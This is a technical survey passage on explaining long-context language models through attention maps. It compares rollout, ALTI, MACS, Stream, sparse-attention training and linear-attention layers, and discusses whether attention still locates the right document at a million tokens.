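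Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the mixed weights as pipe capacities and calculates the maximum flow from each input token to the final position. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so in the example "Ravi" gets 0.65, "his" 0.55 and "lost" 0.5. The computation grows with the fourth power of the input length, so a tenfold longer input takes ten thousand times as long. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) left attention flow out of its experiments for this reason, and the method is far too slow for a million tokens.

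The original evidence for both methods comes from single sentences. Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer model to read a sentence up to a missing verb and predict whether the verb was singular or plural. They replaced each token in turn with an "unknown" marker and compared the change in the prediction with the token's score. Over 2,000 sentences, the average rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention in the last layer, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for attention flow. But raw attention in the first layer reached 0.69, so switching from the last layer to the first gave nearly the whole gain. On a small version of BERT that classified film-review sentences, all three methods had almost no correlation with gradients (0.09 to 0.14).

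Those two models attended in both directions. Abnar and Zuidema warned that in models that attend only backward, as chat models do, rollout and attention flow would favor the first tokens. They recommended first adjusting the weights for how much text each position can attend to.

### What a sink does to the product

The bias they warned about becomes severe when the first token is also an attention sink. Since the first token attends only to itself, any weight that reaches it during the multiplication stays there. Suppose every later token gives the first token a share *s* of its attention in every layer, and the attention path has weight λ against 1 − λ for the residual path. After *L* layers, the share left for all the other tokens together is

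$$(1 - \lambda s)^L$$

The values below are only illustrations, for a model with 32 layers:

| Attention on the first token | Weight of the attention path | Left for all other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 44% |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 44% |

In the first row, which uses the standard half-and-half mixing, a million tokens would share one ten-thousandth of the map. The other rows show that giving the attention path less weight would increase that fraction, as would using a model with hardly any sink, such as the gated models that gave the first token 4.8 percent of their attention.

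In *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models*, Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) saw the problem in Qwen2, Llama 3.2 and other models. The rollout maps looked much the same whatever the input text, with nearly all the weight on a few unimportant tokens such as the beginning marker. The researchers suspected that rollout counts too many steps of attention, so they separated the paths by their number of steps.

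In every layer, a path either goes through attention or skips it, so a model with 32 layers has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, combinations. Rollout gives the two options equal weight in each layer, so every combination has the same weight. The average path goes through attention 16 times, and the 32 combinations with a single attention step together get less than a hundred-millionth of the total weight.

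Liang and colleagues made separate maps for paths with one, two and three steps, and the differences between texts reappeared. They measured this by training an image classifier on maps from Llama and Gemma models to recognize which text each map came from, then testing it on maps from a Qwen2 model. The classifier picked the right text 27.9 percent of the time from rollout maps, 52.6 percent from one-step maps and 76.5 percent from three-step maps. The attention weights evidently contain a lot of text-specific information that rollout obscures. However, the classifier tested only whether the maps were distinctive, not whether they faithfully showed what the model used.

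### Collapse without a sink

Sinks speed up the collapse, but rollout can end up on the first token without them. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved this for a simplified model with backward attention only, no residual path and limits on the size of its weight matrices. As the number of layers grows, the first token's share of the rollout approaches 1 for every text. After *t* layers, the share of any later token *j* is at most

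$$C\,\big(1 - (j-1)\,\varepsilon\big)^t$$

where *C* and ε are positive constants, and ε is smaller than one divided by the number of tokens. The reason is that softmax never gives exactly zero. Every layer passes at least a little weight to the first token, and none of it can return. Restricting each token to a window of recent tokens slows the collapse but doesn't prevent it.

The bound is very loose for long inputs. With a million tokens, ε is below one millionth, so for early tokens the bound stays close to *C* at any realistic depth. A simple case gives a better idea of the speed. If every token spreads its attention evenly over itself and everything before it, a path that starts at the last of *n* tokens reaches the first one after an average of

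$$1 + \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n-1}\right)$$

steps. That is about 10 steps for 4,000 tokens and 15 for a million. A long input therefore offers little protection. Half-and-half rollout over 32 layers takes 16 steps on average, which would put roughly half of the map on the first token even with perfectly even attention.

### Measuring the residual share

Real models don't behave like this, since recent text clearly affects what they write next. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, trace the discrepancy to the residual path, which Wu and colleagues left out of their theorem and which Abnar and Zuidema fixed at one half. They measure it instead. If *x* is the residual stream before a layer's attention and *a* is what the attention adds, the weight of the attention path in that layer is

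$$\lambda = \frac{\lVert x + a \rVert + \lVert a \rVert - \lVert x \rVert}{2\,\lVert x + a \rVert}$$

where the bars denote length. Suppose *x* has length 10 and *a* has length 2. If they point in the same direction, λ is 0.17. If they are at right angles it is 0.11, and if they point in opposite directions it is 0, because the attention only cancels part of what was there. In all three cases, one half would be a large overestimate.

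When λ can vary, the rollout depends on opposing effects. Backward attention shifts weight towards the start of the text, and each additional layer shifts it further. A strong residual path keeps weight where it already is, which favors recent tokens. Positional encoding also favors recent tokens if it raises the scores of nearby text, as ALiBi does. Herasimchyk and colleagues prove each of these effects under the assumption that later tokens attend, on the whole, to later text, which held almost exactly in the models they measured. Together the effects often produce a U shape, but Herasimchyk and colleagues also give a three-token counterexample in which the middle token gets the most weight.

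In their revised theorem, collapse depends on the sum of λ over all layers. If the sum grows without limit, the first token still ends up with all the weight. Any fixed λ makes the sum grow this way, so half-and-half rollout collapses too, and rollout with λ fixed at 0.05 would also collapse, but after more layers. If λ shrinks quickly enough from layer to layer, for example 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the sum stays finite and later tokens keep some of the weight however deep the model is.

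No real model has infinitely many layers, so we can't use the theorem to tell whether a given one has collapsed. But the sum is still useful, because it equals the average number of attention steps on a path. For 32 layers, the sum is 16 if λ is 0.5 and 1.6 if λ is 0.05.

### How well it matches average influence

Herasimchyk and colleagues tested three versions of rollout on ten language models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. They ran each model on three collections of text, for 30 combinations in all, and cut every text to 256 tokens. They measured influence as the gradient of the predicted next token's probability with respect to each input token, averaged at each position over the whole collection.

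Each rollout's error is how far its predicted influence would have to move to match this measured curve, as a fraction of the input's length. The average error was 0.62 for rollout without a residual path, 0.60 for standard half-and-half rollout and 0.09 for the version with measured λ, which was the closest in all 30 combinations. Standard rollout therefore puts its weight, on average, more than half the input's length away from the measured influence.

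Gradients aren't the same as ablation, so the researchers also blanked out one token at a time in one of the collections. The distances hardly changed, at 0.64, 0.63 and 0.10. They also made the output of every attention layer 20 percent weaker or stronger in six models. Rollout correctly predicted whether the influence of the first and last 26 tokens would rise or fall in all 24 comparisons, although it usually overestimated the change. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, it predicted that weaker attention would raise the last tokens' share of influence by 5.3 percentage points, but the measured rise was 2.2.

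At 2,048 tokens, the advantage over half-and-half mixing depends on the model. These are the distances for some of the models on Wikipedia text:

| Model | Half and half, 256 tokens | Half and half, 2,048 tokens | Measured λ, 256 tokens | Measured λ, 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-7B (ALiBi, 30 layers) | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| MPT-7B (ALiBi, 32 layers) | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
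| Falcon-7B (ALiBi, 36 layers) | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| MPT-30B (ALiBi, 48 layers) | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-8B (RoPE, 36 layers) | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (RoPE, 80 layers) | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

The measured version still does best everywhere, but for the first two models half-and-half mixing is nearly as good. The distance penalty probably explains this. For the ALiBi models, Herasimchyk and colleagues set to zero the part of each score that depends on the words, which leaves only the penalty. With the eight standard slopes, an average step of attention then goes back about 63 tokens, and 16 steps go back about 1,000. That is enough to reach the start of a 256-token text but not of a 2,048-token one. In a million-token input, the same rollout would put nearly all its weight on the last few thousand tokens.

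These results are good evidence that rollout with a measured residual share captures how influence depends on position, on average. They provide very little evidence about which passage mattered in a particular input. The ALiBi version barely depends on the words, and the RoPE version averages each layer's map over the whole collection before multiplying, so either would give the same map for a contract and a novel of equal length. Herasimchyk and colleagues state that they aim to explain systematic position bias, not individual inputs. Their curve could be a useful baseline for a measured map, like the dummy documents in calibration, but the longest text they tested was about 2,000 tokens, one five-hundredth of a million-token input.

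### Contributions instead of weights

ALTI is an older repair that does aim at single inputs. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, kept the multiplication of layers but replaced the attention weights with an estimate of what each token contributed. For every position, they split the output of the attention step, *y*, into one vector per token, $T_j$. Each vector includes the attention weight, the value vector and the head's output matrix, and the position's own vector also includes the residual path. A token's contribution depends on how close its vector comes to the whole output:

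$$c_j \propto \max\big(0,\ \lVert y \rVert - \lVert y - T_j \rVert\big)$$

Here the length of a vector is the sum of its numbers with the minus signs dropped. In this invented example, the output is (6, 2), which has length 8:

| Source | Vector | Its length | Distance from the output | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The position's own vector | (5, 1) | 6 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Token A | (2, 0) | 2 | 6 | 0.25 |
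| Token B | (−1, 1) | 2 | 8 | 0 |

Tokens A and B have vectors of equal length, so weighting by length would treat them alike. ALTI gives B no weight because B's vector brings the sum no closer to the output. It also gives little weight to an attention sink with a short value vector. ALTI calculates the residual connection's share from the vectors, so nobody has to choose it.

Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI on BERT by removing the tokens it ranked highest, up to half of the text, and recording how far the probability of the predicted label fell. A larger average fall means a better ranking. Integrated gradients, which they compared with ALTI, averages gradients over a series of inputs between a blank text and the real one.

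| Task | Rollout | Vector lengths, multiplied through the layers | Integrated gradients | ALTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 0.074 | 0.134 | 0.223 | 0.317 |
| Full film reviews | 0.090 | 0.148 | 0.214 | 0.308 |
| Singular or plural verb | 0.108 | 0.273 | 0.315 | 0.372 |

Rollout comes last in every row. Using vector lengths helps, and accounting for direction helps much more, so most of rollout's weakness on these tasks seems to come from the attention weights it multiplies. But BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, and ALTI explains the final vector at a position, not the particular label or word the model chose.

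*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) fixed the second problem by introducing ALTI-Logit, which works on models that generate text. The method starts from the logit, the raw score a model gives to a possible next token. Attention in each layer raises or lowers that score, and the method divides the change among the positions it came from. It then uses ALTI to divide each position's share among the input tokens. Suppose one position adds 10 points and half its content comes from the word "upon", while another adds 4 points and a quarter of its content comes from "upon". The word then gets 5 + 1 = 6 points.

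On GPT-2 and other models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, ALTI-Logit ranked the word that determines the next word's grammar, such as a verb's subject, higher than gradients or erasure did. Its lead was clearest when that word was far from the prediction, though still within the same sentence. The test assumes that the model relied on that word. If the model used another clue, the test would mark a faithful explanation as wrong.

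*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) extends ALTI-Logit to Llama models and describes what the method leaves unexplained. ALTI-Logit assigns the MLPs' direct effect on the score to the MLPs themselves, so no input token gets credit for it. Like weighting by vector length, it also treats the attention weights as fixed, so it ignores how tokens compete for attention. AttnLRP, which the paper also describes, passes credit back through the softmax to the queries and keys.

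### Attention that persists across layers

*Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MACS, which uses only the attention from the latest position to each input token instead of tracing paths. In each layer, MACS takes the highest weight any head gives the token, multiplies it by 0.8 and adds 0.2, so that one layer without attention doesn't reduce the final score to zero. It then multiplies the results across layers. Over three layers, a token with weights of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 scores 0.78, while a token with weights of 1, 0.1 and 0.1 scores 0.08.

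They tested it on Llama 3.1 8B with 350 questions about passages averaging 169 tokens. The first measure was how highly each method ranked the tokens of the correct answer in the passage, where 1 is perfect. For the second, they masked up to a fifth of the passage, starting from either the lowest-ranked or the highest-ranked tokens, and compared how much of the original output remained in each case. A larger difference means a more faithful ranking.

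| Method | Finding the answer | Masking test |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.113 | −0.006 |
| Rollout | 0.147 | 0.082 |
| AttnLRP | 0.565 | 0.323 |
| MACS | 0.601 | 0.315 |

Rollout was barely better than random at finding the answer. When Lan and colleagues changed MACS to average over heads, as rollout does, it still scored 0.570, so averaging can't be the reason rollout did so badly here. The more likely cause is multiplying whole attention maps, the step meant to account for mixing. Direct attention from the position where the model is writing did much better, at least on short passages where the answer is a phrase in the text.

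The score of 0.601 somewhat overstates how well MACS locates the answer. MACS produces a new map for every token the model writes, and each question is scored on the map that ranked the answer best, which a reader who doesn't know the answer couldn't identify. In 97.7 percent of cases, that map came before the model began to write the answer, so a reader who looked only at the maps for the answer's own tokens would usually miss it. The masking test is better evidence that MACS is fairly faithful on these passages, because it averages the maps over the whole output instead of selecting the best one.

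Long inputs would be harder for MACS. A sink gets high attention in layer after layer, which raises its MACS score. The evaluation ranked only tokens in the passage, leaving out the beginning marker and the instructions. Dilution also pushes weights down towards the constant 0.2. A token with a weight of 0.02 in each of 32 layers would score about 12 times as much as a token with no attention, but with a weight of 0.001 it would score only 1.14 times as much. If a model writes a long chain of reasoning before its answer, much of the attention may go to that reasoning, and MACS spreads that attention evenly over the input.

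Lan and colleagues also measured speed and memory on news articles of up to 3,936 tokens. MACS processed all of them with 11 percent more memory than the model alone, while rollout ran out of memory on some of the longer ones.

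## Can a million-token attention map be computed and read?

Rollout ran out of memory on news articles of less than 4,000 tokens, and a map of a million-token input is about 65,000 times larger. In a model that attends only backward, the first token has one weight, the second has two, and so on. For *n* tokens the total per head is

$$\frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

An attention map over a million tokens has about 5 × 10¹¹ weights, which take up one terabyte at two bytes each. Every head in every layer has its own map, so a model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 of them.

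| Weights stored for a million-token input | One head | 1,024 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Rows for one generated token | 2 MB | 2 GB |
| Rows for a 500-token answer | 1 GB | 1 TB |
| Full map | 1 TB | 1,000 TB |

The rows for a single generated token would fit on a phone, while the full set of maps would fill a large storage cluster.

A full map would also be hard to read. On a screen 3,840 pixels wide, each pixel would stand for a square of about 260 by 260 tokens, or 68,000 weights. If each pixel showed the average of its square, a single weight of 0.5 would shrink to about 0.000007. Showing the largest weight would preserve it, but a square with one large weight would look the same as a square with many. A ranked list of passages, taken from the rows for the answer, is more practical.

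### Recomputing the rows

Fast attention code never stores the map. FlashAttention, a standard method, goes through the keys and values in blocks and keeps only two running totals for each query, the softmax denominator and the sum of the value vectors multiplied by their e^score. Here is the four-token example from the first section in two blocks:

| Block | Added to the denominator | Added to the sum of vectors |
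|---|---|---|
| Yesterday, Ravi | 22.80 | (21.75, 20.09) |
| lost, his | 3.72 | (2.00, 4.72) |
| Total | 26.52 | (23.75, 24.80) |

Dividing the second total by the first gives (0.90, 0.94), the same output as before. The code never needed the weight of 0.76 on "Ravi" as a separate number. (Real code also subtracts the largest score so far before computing each exponential, to avoid enormous numbers.)

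Anyone with access to the model's internals can still recover the weights. The model keeps the keys of earlier tokens in memory to generate the next one. Multiplying an answer token's query by those keys recomputes its row of scores, and softmax turns the scores into weights. With 128 numbers per vector, the queries and keys for a million tokens take about half a gigabyte per head, roughly a two-thousandth of the size of the map computed from them.

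Rollout needs the rows of all earlier positions in every layer below the top, as well as the answer's own rows. Softmax gives every earlier position some weight in the answer's top-layer row, and tracing that weight down requires each position's own row in the next layer, and so on to the bottom. ALTI has the same problem because it also multiplies layers, but MACS uses only the rows of the tokens the model generates.

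A program could run rollout without storing the maps. It would start with the answer's row and pass it down one layer at a time, recomputing the weights in blocks and discarding them, so the result would never be longer than a million numbers. It would have to recompute about 5 × 10¹⁴ weights across 1,024 heads. The dot products alone would take 1.3 × 10¹⁷ operations, or five and a half minutes on a chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ per second. The program would also need the queries of every token in every layer, which would take another 260 GB unless it recomputed them too. This is demanding but possible, so rollout's poor accuracy is still the bigger objection to using it at this length.

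### Searching for the strongest blocks

*Stream* (Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) proposes an algorithm of the same name for finding the important parts of every head's map without computing the rest. The algorithm divides the text into blocks of, for example, 32 tokens (roughly a sentence) or 128 tokens (roughly a paragraph). For each block of queries, it looks for the *k* blocks of keys with the highest scores. The score of a pair of blocks is the highest dot product between any query in one and any key in the other.

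The search works by repeated halving. It starts by dividing the keys into *k* equal ranges and splits each range in two. Stream then scores only the first block of each half, keeps the best *k* halves, and splits those again until each range is a single block. In this invented example there are 16 key blocks and *k* is 2:

| Round | Ranges | Blocks scored | Ranges kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–4, 5–8, 9–12, 13–16 | 1, 5, 9, 13 | 5–8, 13–16 |
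| 2 | 5–6, 7–8, 13–14, 15–16 | 5, 7, 13, 15 | 7–8, 13–14 |
| 3 | 7, 8, 13, 14 | 7, 8, 13, 14 | 8, 13 |

A million tokens form 31,250 blocks of 32. With *k* at 100, the search takes about 15 rounds of 200 comparisons for each query block. That is about 3,000 comparisons instead of up to 31,250. If *k* stays fixed, the time grows in proportion to *T* log *T* for an input of *T* tokens, and the memory grows in proportion to *T*.

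This shortcut can discard the passage that matters. If that passage were block 11 in the example, Stream would drop it in the first round because block 9 scored poorly, without scoring block 11 itself. With a million tokens and *k* at 100, one block of 32 tokens would represent about 5,000 tokens in the first round. This is reasonable where neighboring text covers the same topic, but it could easily miss a single instruction hidden in an unrelated document.

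The next step catches some of these mistakes. Stream runs the model with only the selected links and checks whether it still produces the same first two output tokens. A binary search then finds the smallest *k* that passes. Each trial takes less time than two ordinary runs of the model. Rosser and colleagues found that when the first two tokens matched, the model typically reproduced the whole output. They left the first three layers unpruned because attention there is more spread out and pruning it did more damage.

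The reported tests of Stream used two small models. With a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, Stream removed 97 to 99 percent of the links in reasoning texts of 3,000 to 10,000 tokens. With Gemma 3 1B, which had to find a planted sentence, it removed 90 to 96 percent at lengths of up to 20,000 tokens. That is the longest reported input, one fiftieth of the million-token contexts that Stream is meant to analyze.

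Those percentages would still leave too many links at a million tokens. If 4 percent remained, as at 20,000 tokens, each head would have 20 billion of them. The method stays efficient only if each query needs roughly the same number of blocks however long the input gets, and nobody has tested that at this length. Rosser and colleagues also report that their sparse maps take 28,000 to 68,000 times less memory than full ones. Much of this reduction comes from lower resolution, since one entry for a pair of 32-token blocks replaces 1,024 separate weights.

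### What the pruned map leaves out

If a map passes the output test, its remaining links are sufficient, but the full model may have relied on others. For example, if two passages give the same date, a map that keeps only one of them can pass, and the reader would not learn about the other. Rosser and colleagues say that Stream makes no causal claims, and they describe the two-token test as a practical stand-in. Stream also leaves out the MLPs and the residual path.

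Pruning also introduces a position bias. Every query block keeps the same number of key blocks, but later query blocks have more to choose from. With *k* at 6, the tenth block in a text keeps 6 of 10 candidates, while the last block in a million-token input keeps 6 of 31,250. In the planted-sentence tests, pruning made the model worse at finding sentences near the end of longer inputs, with failures above 8,000 tokens. Rosser and colleagues suggest varying *k* with position. Until someone does, a missing link late in a Stream map could come from the pruning rather than the model.

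The older distortions also remain. In the reasoning texts, the blocks that set up the problem and those that stated the final answer received the most attention. Rosser and colleagues think this is probably due to attention sinks at the start and the preference for nearby text at the end. They also found that different heads stood out at different lengths and that these heads became harder to identify as the text grew.

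The paper's most useful experiment compares two Stream maps of the same 1,000-token input. The model failed to retrieve the planted sentence with *k* at 3 but succeeded with *k* at 6. Subtracting the first map from the second left only the added links. In these, the information seemed to reach the output by two routes, one through two blocks in the middle of the text and the other through the last few blocks. This comparison is closer to a causal test than a single map is, because adding the links changed the result. It also shows why the answer's own rows may not be enough to trace what the model used, since some of the information passed through other positions first.

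### Training a model to use fewer links

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, change the model so that there is less to map. They take a trained model and give every possible link an on-off gate, $g_{ij}$, which is open with a probability that depends on the query and the key:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} g_{ij}\,a_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad P(g_{ij}=1) = \sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)$$

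Further training then minimizes the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's prediction error, or loss, below a chosen limit. The pressure to close gates increases while the loss is under the limit and eases when it goes over.

| Model | Parameters | Training length | Links kept | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 64 tokens | 0.22% | 3.48 | 3.50 |
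| OLMo | 7 billion | 512 tokens | 0.44% | 2.24 | 2.29 |

The models lost little ability. OLMo's perplexity rose by about 5 percent, and its scores on standard tests stayed close to the original model's.

Draye and colleagues then looked for the smallest set of heads that accounted for 90 percent of a model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one. They ranked the heads by replacing each head's output with its output on an altered prompt. To copy a sequence of letters, the sparse GPT-2 needed 9 heads and the original 61. Across all tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links. In another test, the original GPT-2 used more than forty heads to complete "The opposite of 'large' is" with "small", while the sparse one used five.

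These are good results for anyone trying to trace a model's internal steps, but the texts are very short. At 512 tokens, 0.44 percent is about one link per token in each head, while at a million tokens it would be about 2,200. Draye and colleagues say that tasks needing dense or long-range attention still have to be explored. The map also explains the retrained model, so it can't be used to audit an answer the original model gave.

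A token can still have an effect when its gate is closed. The gate comes after softmax, so the token still counts in the denominator and lowers the weights on all the others, and dilution continues as before. For the same reason, the weights behind open gates no longer have to add up to one, and a head can switch off by closing all its gates.

### Sparse attention and influential inputs

An earlier study found that an attention map with fewer links, though simpler, can be a worse guide to the input. Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, trained BiLSTM and transformer classifiers on two sets of film reviews and one of newsgroup posts. They replaced softmax with functions such as α-entmax, which can give words a weight of exactly zero, and compared the attention weights with gradients and with the effect of removing each word. On the film reviews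 for which they show this comparison, agreement fell as attention became sparser.

The likely reason is that each vector mixes information from many words. Attention weights agreed much better with the importance of the vectors they were applied to than with the importance of the original words. Meister and colleagues also measured how widely the influence on each vector was spread over the input, on a scale from 0 for a single word to 1 for an even spread. In the transformer for long film reviews, the average was 0.76 with softmax and 0.72 with sparse attention. So even when sparse attention highlighted only a few positions, the vectors at those positions still mixed information from many words. The researchers suspect that sparse attention may even encourage a model to move information between positions before the attention layer selects a few of them.

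The evidence is limited because the models were small and gradients are not the ground truth. The paper also cites a 2020 study by Treviso and Martins in which sparse attention made explanations more useful. Meister and colleagues write that sparser attention spread influence over more words, but the correlations they report, from −0.41 to −0.94, indicate the opposite. Their finding that agreement between attention and word importance fell is firmer.

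Draye and colleagues don't answer this objection. Their main tests switch heads and links on and off, which shows that fewer parts can produce the behavior. They don't remove words or passages from the input and check whether the map had highlighted the influential ones. Their method has an advantage over the older classifiers because it closes links in every layer, leaving fewer routes for mixing. But even with one link per head, a position in a layer with 32 heads could collect information from 32 others, and after two layers from about a thousand. Removing passages from long inputs to a sparse model would settle whether its map highlights the influential ones.

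### Layers without attention weights

Some recent models have no softmax weights to map in most of their layers. Moonshot's model card for *Kimi K3* confirms the split that Rizwan and colleagues reported. Of the model's 93 layers, 69 use a linear method called Kimi Delta Attention and 24 use ordinary softmax attention with gates, so a complete set of maps would cover only 26 percent of the layers. Those 24 layers have 96 heads each, which makes 2,304 maps. The rows for one generated token take about 4.8 GB when the model's window of 1,048,576 tokens is full.

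A linear layer doesn't keep a key and a value for every token. According to codepointer, in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, each of its heads has a single matrix of 128 by 128 numbers instead. Rizwan and colleagues use a simplified version in their small models. The matrix *S* fades a little at each token, by factors in $D_t$ that lie between 0 and 1, and then takes in the new key and value:

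$$S_t = D_t\,S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^{\top}$$

Before the output gate, the head reads from this matrix by multiplying it by the current query. Writing out all the steps gives a coefficient for each earlier token:

$$o_t = \sum_{j \le t} c_{tj}\,v_j, \qquad c_{tj} = q_t^{\top} D_t D_{t-1} \cdots D_{j+1}\,k_j$$

So someone could draw a map for this layer too, but the model never computes these coefficients. Unlike attention weights, they can be negative and don't sum to one.

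Kimi Delta Attention makes these coefficients harder to interpret. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) explains that the layer first looks up what the matrix already holds for a new token's key, then writes only the difference between that and the new value. Suppose the matrix holds the value 5 for some key, and a later token has the same key and the value 8. At full strength and with no fading, the layer adds 3, and the matrix now holds 8. The later token has reduced the earlier token's coefficient to zero. In softmax attention, a later token can reduce an earlier token's share but can't erase its value in this way.

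In the 24 softmax layers, a position with a high attention weight may therefore hold information that linear layers carried there from much earlier in the text. Standard rollout can't trace that information back to its source, because the other 69 layers have no attention maps to multiply. Like Kimi K3, the AliceAI model from November 2026 has three Kimi Delta Attention layers for every layer of full attention.

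According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro keeps the 69 linear layers but limits each query in the other 24 to at most 2,048 positions. A learned component called an indexer selects these positions. If the model has as many heads as Kimi K3, a full set of weights for a million tokens would shrink from about 2,500 TB to 10 TB, and the rows for one generated token to about 9 MB. But those maps leave out the unselected 99.8 percent of the input, so a reader would also need the indexer's scores. A token the indexer didn't select may still have influenced the answer through the linear layers.

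## Does attention still find the right document at a million tokens?

Most of the measurements so far come from inputs far shorter than a million tokens. But in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to pick one document out of a collection and tested it on up to 10,000 documents (about a million tokens). They then examined the model's internals to see where the search failed.

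BlockSearch is a trained version of Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with 28 layers of 16 heads. Every document in the input carries a random four-digit code. The question comes last, and the model has to answer with the code of the gold document. For example, if the question is who first landed on the moon, the model should write the code of a passage about the Apollo program.

BlockSearch's attention is simpler than an ordinary model's. The tokens of a document attend only to earlier tokens of the same document, and only the question and the answer attend to the whole collection. Position numbers restart at zero in every document, and the question always starts at position 300. This design removes two of the distortions from earlier sections. A document's vectors contain nothing from other documents, so a weight on one of them can't reflect information from elsewhere in the collection. All the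 documents are also equally far from the question, so none gains an advantage from its position.

Training always used 256 documents. On MS MARCO, a set of web search questions, the percentage of correct answers in larger collections was as follows:

| Documents | Tokens | Hard distractors per question | BlockSearch | Dense retriever | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 47,000 | 0.25 | 95.8 | 95.5 | 95.0 |
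| 1,000 | 95,000 | 1.5 | 75.2 | 75.2 | 72.8 |
| 2,500 | 237,000 | 5 | 43.8 | 52.8 | 52.0 |
| 5,000 | 474,000 | 12 | 18.8 | 38.5 | 35.0 |
| 10,000 | 948,000 | 24 | 0.2 | 20.2 | 16.2 |

The dense retriever is a conventional search model built from the same Qwen model. It turns the question and each document into separate vectors and picks the document whose vector is closest to the question's. It doesn't use a softmax over the collection, so dilution can't affect it, but its accuracy also fell from 95.5 to 20.2 percent.

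This happens because longer inputs contain more hard distractors, as the third column shows, which makes the choice harder for any method. The full collection has a gold document for each of 400 questions, plus 24 distractors per question that a search model chose for their similarity to the question. The smaller collections keep all 400 gold documents and fill the remaining places with randomly chosen distractors. With 500 documents, only about one question in four has one of its own distractors present, while with 10,000 every question has all 24.

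The dense retriever also declined, so only BlockSearch's additional decline needs a special explanation. That additional decline is clearest on HotpotQA, where at 10,000 documents the dense retriever still found a right document for 79.5 percent of questions, while BlockSearch found one for 0.5 percent.

### What the heads found

Gollapudi and colleagues took their measurements at the last token of the question, just before the model writes the first digit. In each head, they gave every document the highest attention score that any of its tokens received. They then asked whether at least one head in a layer ranked the gold document first, and whether the gold document came first when they added up the scores of all the heads. The two can disagree, as in this invented example:

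| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold document | **9** | 4 | 13 |
| Distractor A | 6 | **8** | **14** |
| Distractor B | 5 | 7 | 12 |

They concentrated on layer 19 because it is the first layer where the first digit of the answer can be read from the model's internal state. In that layer, the gold document ranked first by summed score for 97 percent of the MS MARCO questions with 500 documents and for 1 percent with 10,000.

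The paper gives two conflicting sets of figures for the other measure, the share of questions for which at least one head in layer 19 ranks the gold document first. In one set, the share is essentially 1 however large the collection. In the other, it falls from 0.98 with 500 documents to 0.08 with 10,000. The lower figures seem much safer, so the rest of this section relies on them.

One reason is that every document begins with the same marker token at position zero. No tokens precede it, so its key is the same in every document, and a head whose best match is the marker gives all 10,000 documents the same score. If a tie counts as first place, such a head is credited with finding the gold document every time. Gollapudi and colleagues report that the shared first token absorbs much of the attention in many heads.

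The high figures also seem at odds with the model's accuracy on LIMIT, a test in which the model searches short biographies for a person who likes a given thing. With only 46 documents, the any-head measure was a perfect 1.00, but the model answered 35 percent of the questions correctly. Dilution is unlikely to be the reason, because the model had trained on 256 documents. When the researchers trained a second BlockSearch from SmolLM2-360M, a model from another family, no layer scored above 0.15 on the any-head measure at 10,000 documents.

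The scores still contained a lot of information about where the gold document was. In layer 16 of the Qwen model, with 10,000 documents, the summed scores ranked it in the top 32 for 83.8 percent of questions and in the top 256 for 96.2 percent. A random ranking would give 0.3 and 2.6 percent. Each question has 24 distractors on its own topic, so a place in the top 32 may mean only that the heads attended to the right topic, though that is still a good result in a million tokens.

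### What the layer passed on

A high score doesn't guarantee that a document's content gets any further. A head's output is a sum over tokens, so it divides exactly into a part from the gold document's tokens and a part from everything else. Gollapudi and colleagues did this for all the heads of layer 19 together and compared the lengths of the resulting vectors:

$$\text{gold share} = \frac{\lVert a^{\text{gold}} \rVert}{\lVert a \rVert}$$

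Here *a* is the layer's whole attention output, before the layer adds it to the residual stream. The last column below gives the total attention weight on the gold document in the median head.

| Documents | Length of gold part | Length of the rest | Length of whole output | Gold share | Typical weight on gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 43.0 | 17.5 | 47.5 | 0.91 | 0.0320 |
| 1,000 | 31.0 | 21.1 | 45.4 | 0.68 | 0.0152 |
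| 2,500 | 7.6 | 33.6 | 43.0 | 0.18 | 0.0039 |
| 5,000 | 2.1 | 34.6 | 36.9 | 0.06 | 0.0010 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 29.9 | 30.3 | 0.01 | 0.0002 |

(The two parts don't add up to the whole because they point in different directions.)

The whole output passed to the later layers shrank by only 36 percent, but the part from the right ("gold") document fell almost to zero. The same happened in the SmolLM2 version, where the gold share fell from 0.64 to zero.

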